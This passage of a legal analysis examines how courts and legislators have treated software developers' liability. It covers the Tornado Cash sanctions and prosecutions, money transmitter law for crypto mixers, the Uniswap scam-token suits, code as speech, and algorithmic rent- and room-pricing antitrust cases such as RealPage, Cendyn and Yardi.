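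The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The users argued that an immutable smart contract is not property, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed. Willett started from dictionary definitions of property as something a person can own, and ownership normally includes the right to exclude others. Nobody can exclude anyone from the pools. Even the sanctions had not kept the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

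The Treasury then turned to OFAC's own definition of property, which includes contracts and services "of any nature". Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and an immutable program has nobody on the other side. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, whose owner makes a standing offer to customers. Willett replied that the owner of a vending machine can unplug it. He thought "services" implied human effort, and described the pools as tools that people use to perform a service. The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools much as an inventor profits from a patent, but the fees came from the mutable relayer register.

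The ruling is one of the clearest wins for a category claim, but it is fairly narrow. Willett did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could sanction, or whether OFAC could block its mutable contracts. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* therefore doubts that the ruling helps projects that keep some control. Lazarus itself was still on the blacklist. Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) notes that people are always involved in a technology, and the ruling leaves the government free to pursue them. Willett also invited Congress to update the 1977 Act.

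The Treasury first tried to limit the judgment to the immutable contracts, according to the DeFi Education Fund. Then, on 21 March 2025, it took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) notes that the department presented this as a discretionary choice prompted by "novel legal and policy issues", not as something the court had forced on it. In April the trial judge, Robert Pitman, ruled that the case was still live because OFAC could sanction Tornado Cash again, and he permanently barred OFAC from enforcing the original sanctions. After the delisting, OFAC (2025) still kept one individual blocked, Roman Semenov, a co-founder whom American prosecutors had also charged.

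### The Dutch court looks at the design

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, another of the developers, two days after the 2022 sanctions. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison.

Pertsev argued that he had only made a tool to protect privacy and could not stop criminals from using pools that ran by themselves. This defence had an unusually strong factual basis. The judges replied that the pools ran by themselves because he and his colleagues had built them that way. The developers had also included no effective check on where deposits came from, though they knew thieves were using the service.

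The deciding element was intent. Under Dutch law, a person can act intentionally by knowingly accepting a considerable chance that something will happen, even without wanting it to, which lawyers call conditional intent. This makes loss of control a much weaker defence, because the court can consider what the developers accepted when they gave up control as well as what they could do afterwards. Judge Wilson took nearly the opposite approach in *Grokster* in 2003, excusing companies that learned of particular infringements only after they could no longer prevent them.

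One difficulty with the Dutch approach is that almost anyone who releases a strong privacy tool, including the makers of encrypted messaging apps, accepts a considerable chance that criminals will use it. The court distinguished Tornado Cash by finding that its purpose was concealment. But people who don't want strangers to know their salary also want to conceal payments from the public. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 a court released him with an electronic tag to prepare his case. A Dutch appeal court considers the facts afresh, so it can reassess what he knew.

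### Who counts as a money transmitter?

American prosecutors could also use the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires money transmitters to register with the Treasury, identify their customers and report suspicious payments. A money transmitter is a business that accepts money, or something that substitutes for it, from one person and passes it on to another. In May 2019 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces these rules, published guidance on how they apply to cryptocurrency.

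For services that help people manage their coins, FinCEN considered who owned the value, where it was stored, whether the owner dealt directly with the payment system, and whether the intermediary had total independent control. For mixers, it treated anyone who accepts coins and sends them on in a way that hides their source as a money transmitter, but not someone who only supplies software for doing this, because supplying tools is a different trade. That is close to an official version of the toolmaker claim. But FinCEN added that where a decentralised application itself accepts and transmits value, the rules can apply to the application, its owners or operators, or both, so a developer could find support for either answer in the guidance.

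Section 1960 of the federal criminal code carries up to five years in prison. It covers businesses that transmit money without a required state licence, without registering with FinCEN, or while knowing that the money comes from crime. A prosecutor relying on the third ground does not have to show that the business had a duty to register. The defendant's best reply is then that it never "transmitted" money because it never held any.

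The operator of an old-fashioned mixer, which takes its customers' coins, cannot give this reply. Roman Sterlingov, who ran one called Bitcoin Fog, lost an appeal about venue and identity in September 2026. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found that prosecutors had tied his conduct to Washington and had reliable forensic evidence linking him to the service.

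Samourai Wallet was a harder case. Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill made a Bitcoin wallet whose mixing feature, Whirlpool, combined several users' payments into one transaction. Users kept their own keys throughout, so the founders could not take or redirect the coins. But the founders ran the server that matched users, and could have turned it off. "Control" could therefore mean power over the money, which they lacked, or power over the service, which they had.

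In August 2023, before the indictment, FinCEN staff told prosecutors that the 2019 guidance suggested Samourai was not a money transmitter because it did not take custody. The defence learned of this only in 2025 and argued that it showed the founders had little warning. Both men still pleaded guilty on 30 July 2025 to conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. CryptoSlate's *Samourai Wallet founders plead guilty to unlicensed money transmission* reports that prosecutors dropped the money-laundering charge in return and the men agreed to forfeit $237 million. Rodriguez was sentenced to five years in prison and Hill to four.

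Because of the pleas, no judge decided whether a service that does not take custody of funds transmits money. The pleas also followed damaging evidence from the founders' own writing, which, as in *Grokster*, hurt them at least as much as the software did. Prosecutors said that Rodriguez had written in a private message that mixing was money laundering for bitcoin, and that Hill had promoted the product on a forum for dark-web users.

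### Roman Storm's divided jury

Roman Storm, the Tornado Cash founder who lived in the United States, went to trial. Prosecutors charged him in August 2023 with three conspiracies: to launder money, to violate sanctions on North Korea and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues (2025), in *A Whirlwind of Change*, pointed out that neither *Van Loon* nor the delisting directly affected the founders' prosecutions. That is because none of the three charges required proof that the pools were anyone's property.

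Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to dismiss the case, arguing in part that he never controlled users' money. Prosecutors replied that a thing can transfer something without controlling it, as a frying pan transfers heat and a USB cable transfers data. Failla refused in September 2024, holding that section 1960 does not require control of the funds.

The frying pan comparison shows that "transfer" can have a broad meaning, but it is a poor guide to who is responsible, because a pan's manufacturer is not in the business of transferring heat. Section 1960 punishes people who run a business, so the better evidence against Storm concerned the parts of Tornado Cash that people still ran. Prosecutors said that the founders paid for and maintained the website, set up the relayer system and made millions of dollars by selling TORN. When Lazarus began sending the proceeds of a huge theft through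 the pools in spring 2022, the founders added a filter to the website, but it blocked only addresses on the sanctions list, so a thief could get past it by first moving the coins to a new address.

On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of the money-transmitting conspiracy and could not agree on the other two charges. Juries don't give reasons, but the charges required different states of mind. For the money-transmitting charge, prosecutors relied on the part of section 1960 that covers money the defendant knows came from crime. The sanctions charge required a wilful violation, and the laundering charge required an agreement to launder. Jurors might have accepted that Storm knew criminal money was passing through the pools and still doubted that he had agreed to help the thieves.

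Storm has asked Failla to overturn the conviction, arguing among other things that the evidence did not show he intended to help criminals. In March 2026 prosecutors said they wanted to try him again on the two undecided charges. An appeal on the meaning of section 1960 would go to the Second Circuit, which has already read the law broadly for crypto exchanges, according to Harris and Saini (2026) in *Second Circuit Affirms Broad Interpretation of Federal Money Transmitter Laws*. That isn't a good sign for Storm, though exchanges typically hold their customers' money and the Tornado Cash founders did not.

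### The Uniswap claimants sue whoever they can find

Failla also presided over the leading civil case on developers' liability, in which the developers won every ruling on the merits. On Uniswap, anyone can list a token by pooling it with an established one, such as ether. Some issuers wait for buyers and then withdraw the ether, leaving the buyers with worthless tokens. In 2022 a group of buyers sued Uniswap Labs, the company behind the exchange, along with its chief executive, Hayden Adams, and its investors. The investors included Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, which later became defendants in the Lido case too.

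The buyers did not know who had issued the tokens. As Fortune (2023) reported, Judge Failla wrote that this left them with "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant". She dismissed the federal claims in August 2023 and compared the case to suing the payment apps Venmo or Zelle over a drug deal.

The Second Circuit affirmed that part of her decision in *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025). One claim rested on a statute that makes the seller of an unregistered security liable to the buyer. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a seller is either the owner who passes title or someone who successfully solicits the purchase for financial gain. The issuers owned the tokens, and Adams's posts about the safety of Uniswap did not solicit purchases of these particular tokens. A second claim asked the court to cancel unlawful contracts, but the contracts at issue were between buyers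 and issuers. The judges agreed with Failla that it "defies logic" to hold the drafter of a smart contract liable under the law behind this second claim for a third party's misuse of the platform.

That sentence has become popular with developers, who often overstate its legal weight. The decision is a summary order, which does not bind later courts. The judges were also interpreting two securities statutes, and they did not rely on the code being immutable. They compared Uniswap to the New York Stock Exchange, which has plenty of control over its own market, so their reasoning would probably also have protected a developer who could shut the exchange down.

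The Second Circuit also told Failla to consider the buyers' state-law claims, and she dismissed them on 2 March 2026. To show that Uniswap had aided and abetted fraud, the buyers needed facts suggesting that it actually knew of the frauds and gave substantial assistance. General warnings about scams did not prove knowledge of these tokens, according to Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses 'Scam Token' State Law Claims*, and complaints that arrived after the event came too late. Failla rejected the argument that Uniswap had deliberately avoided finding out, because the buyers had not alleged that it suspected a particular fact and then refrained from confirming it, as National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026) explains. She also held that creating a place where fraud could happen is not the same as helping to commit it.

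The buyers' unjust enrichment claim against Uniswap failed because they had not alleged that it collected any fees in the relevant period. DL News has since reported that token holders voted to switch on a fee across several blockchains, so a future claimant might do somewhat better on that point.

Failla's rulings against Storm and for Uniswap can be reconciled. The plaintiffs suing Uniswap had to show that the defendants knew of particular frauds before they happened. Storm's prosecutors had evidence that the mixer's founders knew a particular group of thieves was using it and kept the website and relayers running. Failla also observed that a bank doesn't assist a launderer merely because the launderer uses it. This is true of aiding and abetting, but the Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to look for launderers, and banks pay large penalties for failing to do so. Much of the dispute over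 money transmission is about whether programmers should have that duty too.

### A promise not to prosecute

The Justice Department's position changed while these cases were under way. In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to stop targeting exchanges and mixers for the acts of their users or for unwitting breaches of regulations. The following month, Storm's prosecutors dropped the part of the money-transmitting charge that rested on his failure to register, but kept the part about criminal proceeds. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the criminal division, told a crypto audience that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He added that the department would not bring new charges of the kind Storm was convicted on if the software is truly decentralised and only automates transactions between users, and the developer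 has no custody or control of users' assets.

This promise is fairly generous, but it only covers how officials will use their discretion. It does not change section 1960, and a later administration could withdraw it. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring a federal charge, so a later Justice Department could still charge someone who releases a mixer today. Enforcement has also continued against businesses that hold customers' money. Troutman Pepper Locke's *DOJ's Money Laundering, Narcotics, and Forfeiture Section Enforces AML Requirements* (2026) describes guilty pleas by a defunct crypto exchange and its former technology chief, and the arrest of its former chief executive.

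Michael Lewellen, a programmer, sought firmer legal protection. He had written Pharos, software that uses smart contracts to raise money for charitable causes, but had held off releasing it for fear of prosecution. In January 2025 he asked a federal court in Texas to declare that publishing it would not make him a money transmitter. The court dismissed the suit in 2026 because he lacked standing, the requirement that a claimant face a real injury that the court can remedy. Someone who sues before any prosecution has to show a credible threat of one, and the government's new policy made that harder, even though it was too weak to protect Lewellen from a future prosecutor.

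Only Congress or an appeals court can settle the question for good. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Emmer first introduced in 2018, would exempt developers and service providers from money-transmitter rules if they cannot move users' assets on their own. The House included a version in the CLARITY Act, a broad crypto market bill it passed 294 to 134 in July 2025. Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced the measure separately in January 2026, while the Senate was still working on its own market bill. Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected that it would weaken section 1960. A House bill from February 2026 would amend section 1960 directly to cover only people who control someone else's money.

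These bills would apply the money-transmitter rules only to people who control the money, so on their face they would protect Samourai's founders as well as a programmer who has published a tool and walked away. There is a reasonable case for this test, because control is easier to establish than intent and developers could tell in advance whether they had control. But a company could run a mixer's website, advertise the mixer to thieves and collect fees, and still escape the rules because it never held the coins. Prosecutors would then have to prove laundering, the charge on which Storm's jury could not agree.

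### Is code speech?

Even if Congress does nothing, developers can invoke the First Amendment. The ruling that helps them most came in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. American export rules treated such programs much like weapons and required a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that source code, the form of a program that people read and write, was speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It therefore found that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained publication. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, which gave Bernstein most of what he wanted but left no binding precedent.

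The Second Circuit's decision in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) binds federal judges in Manhattan. Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court agreed that computer code is speech but still upheld an order to take the program down. It reasoned that code both expresses ideas and makes machines do things, and that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. A law aimed at what a program does must serve a substantial interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary, a test that governments often pass.

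The free speech argument has not done well in the Tornado Cash cases. OFAC said people could still read and share the code as long as they didn't use the pools for transactions. The users in *Van Loon* lost their First Amendment claim before the trial judge and, as Willett notes, did not appeal on it. In Storm's case, Failla accepted that code can be expressive but held that the Constitution does not protect what a program does in the same way as what its author expresses. Maintaining a website, arranging relayers and selling tokens are conduct by any ordinary standard, and protecting the code as speech would not protect them.

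The speech argument is much stronger for someone who only publishes code. If posting a mixer's source code were enough for a conviction, posting an encryption program, or an academic paper that contains one, might be enough too whenever the author knew that criminals would find it useful. Deploying the code on a blockchain is harder to classify, because it takes a single transaction and uses the same text but also sets the program running. A programmer who does this with no website, fees or token, and then discards the keys, has done far less than Storm. Under the Dutch court's reasoning, that programmer could still be guilty if they knew who was likely to use the program. No American appeals court appears to have ruled on such a prosecution, and the Justice Department's current policy makes a ruling unlikely soon.

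## Is it price-fixing when competitors let the same software set their prices?

A company that sells pricing software signs contracts with its customers, takes in their data and tells them what to charge, so it can't easily say that it only published a tool. Tornado Cash's developers, by contrast, had no contracts with the thieves who used their pools. The software company and its customers usually argue that the law against price-fixing doesn't cover their conduct. In the United States that law covers only agreements, and each customer can say that it agreed only to buy software.

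Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, bans any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Judges read this as requiring an agreement. Suppose two petrol stations are across the road from each other. If one owner raises the price by five cents, sees the other follow and leaves it there, drivers pay more, but neither owner has broken the law. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. If the owners had agreed on the increase by phone, they would have committed a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

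Even if competitors did agree, the agreement is illegal only if it is unreasonable. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up markets are illegal per se, which means the court presumes harm and won't consider arguments that the prices were fair. Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, by studying the market and weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Rule-of-reason cases take years and a lot of expert evidence, and defendants usually win, so much of the litigation over pricing software is about which standard applies.

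Competitors seldom put price-fixing agreements in writing, so claimants may rely on parallel conduct together with what courts call "plus factors", such as a motive to collude or behaviour that would make no sense unless rivals did the same.

European Union law is somewhat broader because it also bans "concerted practices". In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the EU Court of Justice described these as coordination between firms that falls short of an agreement but "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". The petrol stations would still be within the law, since firms may watch their rivals and adapt. But if one owner told the other next week's prices, that could be illegal even if the other promised nothing in return.

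### Software that carried out an agreement

The first cases were easy because the competitors had agreed on prices before they used software to set them. David Topkins sold posters on Amazon's marketplace. US prosecutors said that in 2013 and 2014 he and other sellers agreed on the prices of certain posters, and that he wrote code instructing his pricing software to follow the agreement. Topkins pleaded guilty in 2015 and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine. The code was evidence against him because it recorded what he had agreed to do.

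The British case against Trod involved the same trade. Trod and a rival, GB eye, agreed in 2011 not to undercut each other's posters and frames on Amazon's UK site when no third seller was cheaper. They tried to do this by hand, found it laborious and configured repricing software instead. When the software's prices broke the agreement, staff at the two firms contacted each other to fix the problem. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod £163,371. GB eye paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

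The EU Court of Justice faced a harder case in *Eturas* (2016) because nobody showed that the competitors had spoken to one another. About 30 Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through a shared booking system called E-TURAS. In 2009 its administrator told them through the system that it would cap online discounts at 3%, then changed the software to enforce the cap. Agencies could still give bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

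The Court held that, given the presumption of innocence, sending the message did not by itself prove that the agencies had read it. But a court could presume that an agency that knew the message's content had joined a concerted practice, unless the agency had publicly distanced itself, reported the matter to the authorities or offered other evidence, such as regularly giving larger discounts. An agency could therefore break the law by reading the message, saying nothing and making no change in the software. An American court would probably have required somewhat more evidence than an agency's silence.

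### A guy named Bob

The Lithuanian system is an example of what American lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a common partner (the hub) instead of talking directly. It legally counts as price-fixing only if the competitors also have an agreement with one another, called the "rim". Without a rim, they have only separate contracts with the same supplier.

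Courts can infer an agreement among competitors without proof that they communicated with each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain in Texas sent the same letter to eight film distributors, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The letter named all eight, so each knew that the others had received the same demand. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed it, but the Supreme Court held that they had conspired, because they went along with the scheme knowing that it depended on joint action.

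Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, applied this idea to software in a 2017 speech. She imagined a guy named Bob who collects confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tells them all how to price. If it isn't acceptable for Bob to do that, she said, it probably isn't acceptable for an algorithm either.

The test is a good answer to anyone who thinks that automating the arithmetic changes the law, but its result depends on what Bob does. If he advises five hotels and keeps their files apart, he is an ordinary consultant. He may also read the prices that hotels advertise and advise each client on them, provided the clients haven't agreed with one another to follow his advice. He is in legal trouble if he uses one client's private figures to advise another and they all know it. A lawyer can ask Bob which of these he did, but with software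 the answer is in code that the vendor keeps secret, and claimants usually have to sue before they can see it.

### How RealPage set rents

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest American seller of software for setting apartment rents. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products took private data directly from the programs landlords use to run their buildings, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. In the newer product, one model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat, and two others predicted how likely existing tenants were to renew. The software combined these predictions with other inputs to recommend a rent for each type of flat. Rules called guardrails could then override the models, and prosecutors said the guardrails tended to push rents up.

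Private data matters because advertised rents don't show what tenants actually pay or how many leases are about to end. A landlord with 20 empty flats who doesn't know this about the building across the street may cut the rent to be safe. A program with lease data from both buildings can show that a cut is unnecessary.

Pricing software could also lower prices. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, cites a 2019 article by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker in which better forecasts make it more tempting to undercut a rival when customers will pay most. RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that its use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies". But ProPublica also reports prosecutors' account of one landlord who began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. That account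 alone is weak evidence that the software raised rents, because it doesn't show what the landlord would have charged without it.

Dozens of tenants sued after ProPublica investigated RealPage in 2022, and the cases ended up before Waverly Crenshaw, a federal judge in Nashville. In December 2023 he let the main claims proceed. He found it the most persuasive evidence of agreement that each landlord had given RealPage its private data, knowing that RealPage would require the same from the landlord's competitors and use all of it to recommend rents. But he applied the rule of reason instead of treating the conduct as per se illegal, partly because landlords could reject the recommendations. By October 2025 more than two dozen landlords had agreed to pay over $141 million to settle.

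The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants the following January. Its announcement of the first complaint quoted RealPage's own descriptions of its products, including "a rising tide raises all ships". As in *Grokster*, the company's marketing helped the case against it.

The department relied on the contracts that everyone admitted signing. It argued that these contracts together harmed competition, first because each landlord had agreed to share sensitive data with RealPage, and separately because each had agreed to use software designed to align prices. Neither argument required proof that the landlords had agreed with one another, but both required proof of harm to competition. The department also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software, arguing that a rival could match its data only by signing up landlords on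 similar terms.

### What the settlement allows

The Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement on 24 November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina signed it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing.

The terms distinguish between running the software and training it. When the program recommends a rent for a particular building, it can generally use only that owner's private data and public information. When RealPage trains its models, it may still use other landlords' private data, but only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. Its existing models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. A model built this way can learn how tenants across North Carolina responded to rent increases the year before last, but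 that is of very little use for predicting what a rival in Charlotte will charge next month.

The settlement also bars RealPage from obstructing a landlord who wants to reject a recommended rent. A landlord who wants the software to accept recommendations automatically must choose the settings individually, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. RealPage must stop collecting private information through market surveys and stop discussing pricing strategies at its customer meetings. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

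Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, called the settlement a sham and told Common Dreams that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". He is right if the landlords have agreed to follow the software, because such an agreement is price-fixing whatever data the software uses. If they haven't, the use of private data is often the best evidence that they were cooperating. The settlement removes that evidence and leaves open whether landlords who rely on the revised software are colluding.

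It also left the government's theory untested in court. State cases against RealPage continued, and WSOC-TV in Charlotte confirmed that North Carolina's was still active. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, had already settled with the department, and a judge approved that agreement in March 2026, according to Courthouse News.

### Why the courts split

The rulings seem to conflict because claimants made different allegations about what the software did with private data, and because some judges were ruling on complaints and others on evidence. On a motion to dismiss, the judge has to assume the claimants' factual allegations are true.

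| Case | Court | Rivals' private data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage tenants' suits | Federal trial court, Nashville, 2023 | Alleged to be pooled | Went ahead under the rule of reason |
| *Duffy v. Yardi* | Federal trial court, Seattle, 2024 | Alleged to be pooled | Went ahead as per se price-fixing |
| *Gibson v. Cendyn* | Ninth Circuit, 2025 | No pooling alleged | Dismissed |
| *Mach v. Yardi* | California trial court, 2025 | Evidence showed no use of it | Vendor and landlords won |
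| *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars* | Third Circuit, 2026 | Alleged to be pooled | Revived after dismissal |

*Gibson* and *Cornish-Adebiyi* both concerned a program sold by Cendyn, and formerly owned by Rainmaker, that recommends room rates to casino hotels. Guests in Las Vegas sued first, in *Gibson*. They argued that the hotels had agreed to use the program and follow its prices, and also that the hotels' individual licences with Cendyn were unlawful when taken together. A trial judge dismissed both claims, and the guests appealed only the second, which did not allege any agreement among the hotels.

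In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (reproduced on FindLaw), Judge Carlos Bea wrote for the Ninth Circuit that competing hotels would "undoubtedly" break the law by agreeing among themselves to abide by a third party's recommendations. But he had to assume they had made no such agreement, and on that assumption licensing pricing software was an ordinary purchase, like hiring a tax adviser. If several hotels paid the same firm to research their customers, they might all offer late checkout at a higher price, and each would still want to take guests from the others. According to the program's marketing, hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations, but Bea thought they might have done so because they trusted it or found it convenient.

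He noted in a footnote that the analysis might differ if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information among its customers, which the guests had not alleged. In another footnote, he left open whether a firm restrains trade when it gives someone else binding control of its prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). That refusal does not show whether the justices agreed with him.

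The Justice Department's second theory against RealPage, that many separate licences added up to a violation, is quite close to the one Bea rejected. The main difference is that RealPage admittedly had access to rivals' private data, and prosecutors said its software used that data.

Hotel guests in Atlantic City alleged that the program processed each hotel's private prices and occupancy figures "along with" the same data from its competitors, a claim the Las Vegas guests had dropped. The trial judge thought this didn't show that the data was pooled and dismissed the case in 2024. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed, in an opinion by Judge Theodore McKee. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) says the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss.

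In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), McKee wrote that requiring more detail would mean expecting the guests to explain secret software before they could examine it. He found the rim in the allegation that each hotel knew its recommended rates came from everyone's private data and knew that the others understood this too. This is similar to the reasoning in *Interstate Circuit*, where the distributors' knowledge played much the same part as the message that the Lithuanian travel agencies may or may not have read.

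The hotels replied that they had signed up over 14 years, from 2004 to 2018, which was too slow to suggest a conspiracy. McKee answered that the guests relied on what the hotels did together from mid-2018, once all of them were using the program, and didn't claim that the conspiracy began when the hotels signed up. He added that software can improve over time, so collusion might become possible years after the first customer signed up.

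The hotels also argued that they could always override the program. McKee cited the rule that an agreement among competitors on prices is price-fixing even if they don't always stick to it. The guests had also alleged that Cendyn told hotels to override only in cases of "need and extreme circumstances", and scored them on how often they did it. These allegations make the 90% acceptance rate more suspicious than it looked in *Gibson*. A hotel may accept most recommendations because it likes them, but a vendor that sells only advice has less reason to discourage overrides.

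The economic evidence is more mixed than McKee allowed. Casino hotels have an unusual reason to fill rooms cheaply, because guests gamble. Yet between 2017 and 2019 the Atlantic City hotels' occupancy fell by about 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them, though general inflation accounts for about 14 points of that increase. McKee wrote that "we can think of no other explanation" but collusion for the hotels' confidence that rivals wouldn't cut prices. But a few large hotels can also avoid a price war by watching each other's prices, without any agreement, as McKee accepted earlier in the opinion. Bea gave another possible explanation, which is that hotels usually want profit, and a fuller hotel is not always more profitable. Hard Rock, one of the defendants, had no clear upward trend in its rates, and its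 occupancy mostly rose.

Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, say the two appeals may conflict, which could bring the issue to the Supreme Court. The conflict seems fairly small, since both courts would hold it illegal for hotels to agree to follow the program, and both treated the sharing of private data as important. The New Jersey case has gone back to the trial court, where the guests will have to prove their allegations. No Supreme Court review had been reported by early December 2026.

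### When someone looks inside the software

In *Duffy v. Yardi*, renters in Seattle said that landlords had accepted an invitation from Yardi Systems, a competitor of RealPage, to trade sensitive data for the chance to charge more. The Justice Department supported the renters in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024), which argued that an agreement to use the same algorithm can be illegal even if the landlords keep some discretion over prices. In December 2024 Judge Robert Lasnik let the case proceed and held that the per se rule applied. Foley & Lardner's *Federal Court Applies Antitrust Standard of Per Se Illegality to "Algorithmic Pricing" Case* (2025) notes that earlier courts had used the rule of reason at this stage.

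Renters in California made similar allegations in *Mach v. Yardi*, but there the judge ruled on the evidence, granting summary judgment to Yardi and the landlords in October 2025. Inside Class Actions calls it the first algorithmic price-fixing case that a court decided at summary judgment. The evidence about how the program worked was critical. Yardi (2025) says that the program does not use any client's confidential prices to make recommendations to others, and by design cannot.

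The California ruling does not bind Lasnik, but it makes his decision look more provisional. Yardi has asked him for summary judgment too, which the renters opposed in March 2026, according to Law360's *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*. He appears not to have ruled on it by early December. Later in March 2026, he dismissed ten out-of-state landlords because his court had no jurisdiction over them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties* (2026). Renters could presumably still sue those landlords in their home states, so this was only a local version of the no-defendant problem.

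Lasnik and Crenshaw chose different standards for products that, as alleged, were similar. Crenshaw's approach is probably safer when the program is new and a judge knows little about it, since the per se rule was meant for practices that courts already know to be harmful. Lasnik's approach follows more naturally if the claimants can prove that the landlords agreed with one another. Landlords who have agreed on a method for setting rents have fixed prices, and it shouldn't matter that the method is complicated. In 1960 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association that had circulated a price list. No dealer had to follow the list, but the court found it enough that the dealers had agreed to start from it.

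### California and New York rewrite the test

Legislators in two large states acted without waiting for the courts. California's AB 325, signed in October 2025, amended the state's antitrust law from 1 January 2026. It applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. The definition doesn't distinguish private data from public data.

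The law creates two offences. The first is using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which mostly confirms what the older law already covered. The second, which is more novel, is using or distributing the algorithm and coercing someone else to adopt the price it recommends. A claimant who can show coercion does not have to prove that the competitors agreed with each other. But the statute doesn't define coercion, so Cendyn's alleged practice of scoring hotels on their overrides might count, or a court might call it ordinary customer management.

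AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. A complaint under California's antitrust law must plausibly allege an agreement, but it doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out the defendants having acted independently. Federal judges have often dismissed complaints for lacking such facts. The trial judge in the Atlantic City case might have found it harder to dismiss the guests' claims under the California rule. The change would have helped the *Mach* renters less, because they lost on the evidence.

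New York went further, but only for residential rents. Section 340-b of its General Business Law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, applies to software that performs a "coordinating function". This means collecting prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, analysing them and recommending rents or other lease terms. A company breaks the law if it knowingly or recklessly helps landlords avoid competing by running such software. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents by the software's recommendations is treated as having joined an unlawful agreement. The category claim fails here because the statute defines this use of the software as agreeing. Congress responded to *Williams* in much the same way with its bank fraud statute.

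Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) reports that RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, on 26 November 2025, two days after announcing its federal settlement. RealPage argues that New York's algorithmic pricing law violates the First Amendment by restricting lawful advice and analysis. In January 2026 New York asked the court to dismiss the suit. James argued that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge much more than a competitive market would allow, according to Multifamily Dive. Dixon's *RealPage Flags Justices' Therapy Ruling In NY Law Challenge* (2026) describes how RealPage told the judge in April about a Supreme Court decision against Colorado's ban on conversion therapy. That case concerned what therapists may say to clients, and RealPage says the decision shows which standard the judge should apply. No ruling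 on New York's law appears to have come by early December.

RealPage has a better speech argument than Tornado Cash's developers had. A recommended rent is a statement that a landlord can read and reject, and the federal settlement now requires RealPage to let landlords reject it. The settlement helps RealPage in New York because it makes the product look more like advice. Under *Corley*, the argument is much weaker when a program uploads its prices automatically.

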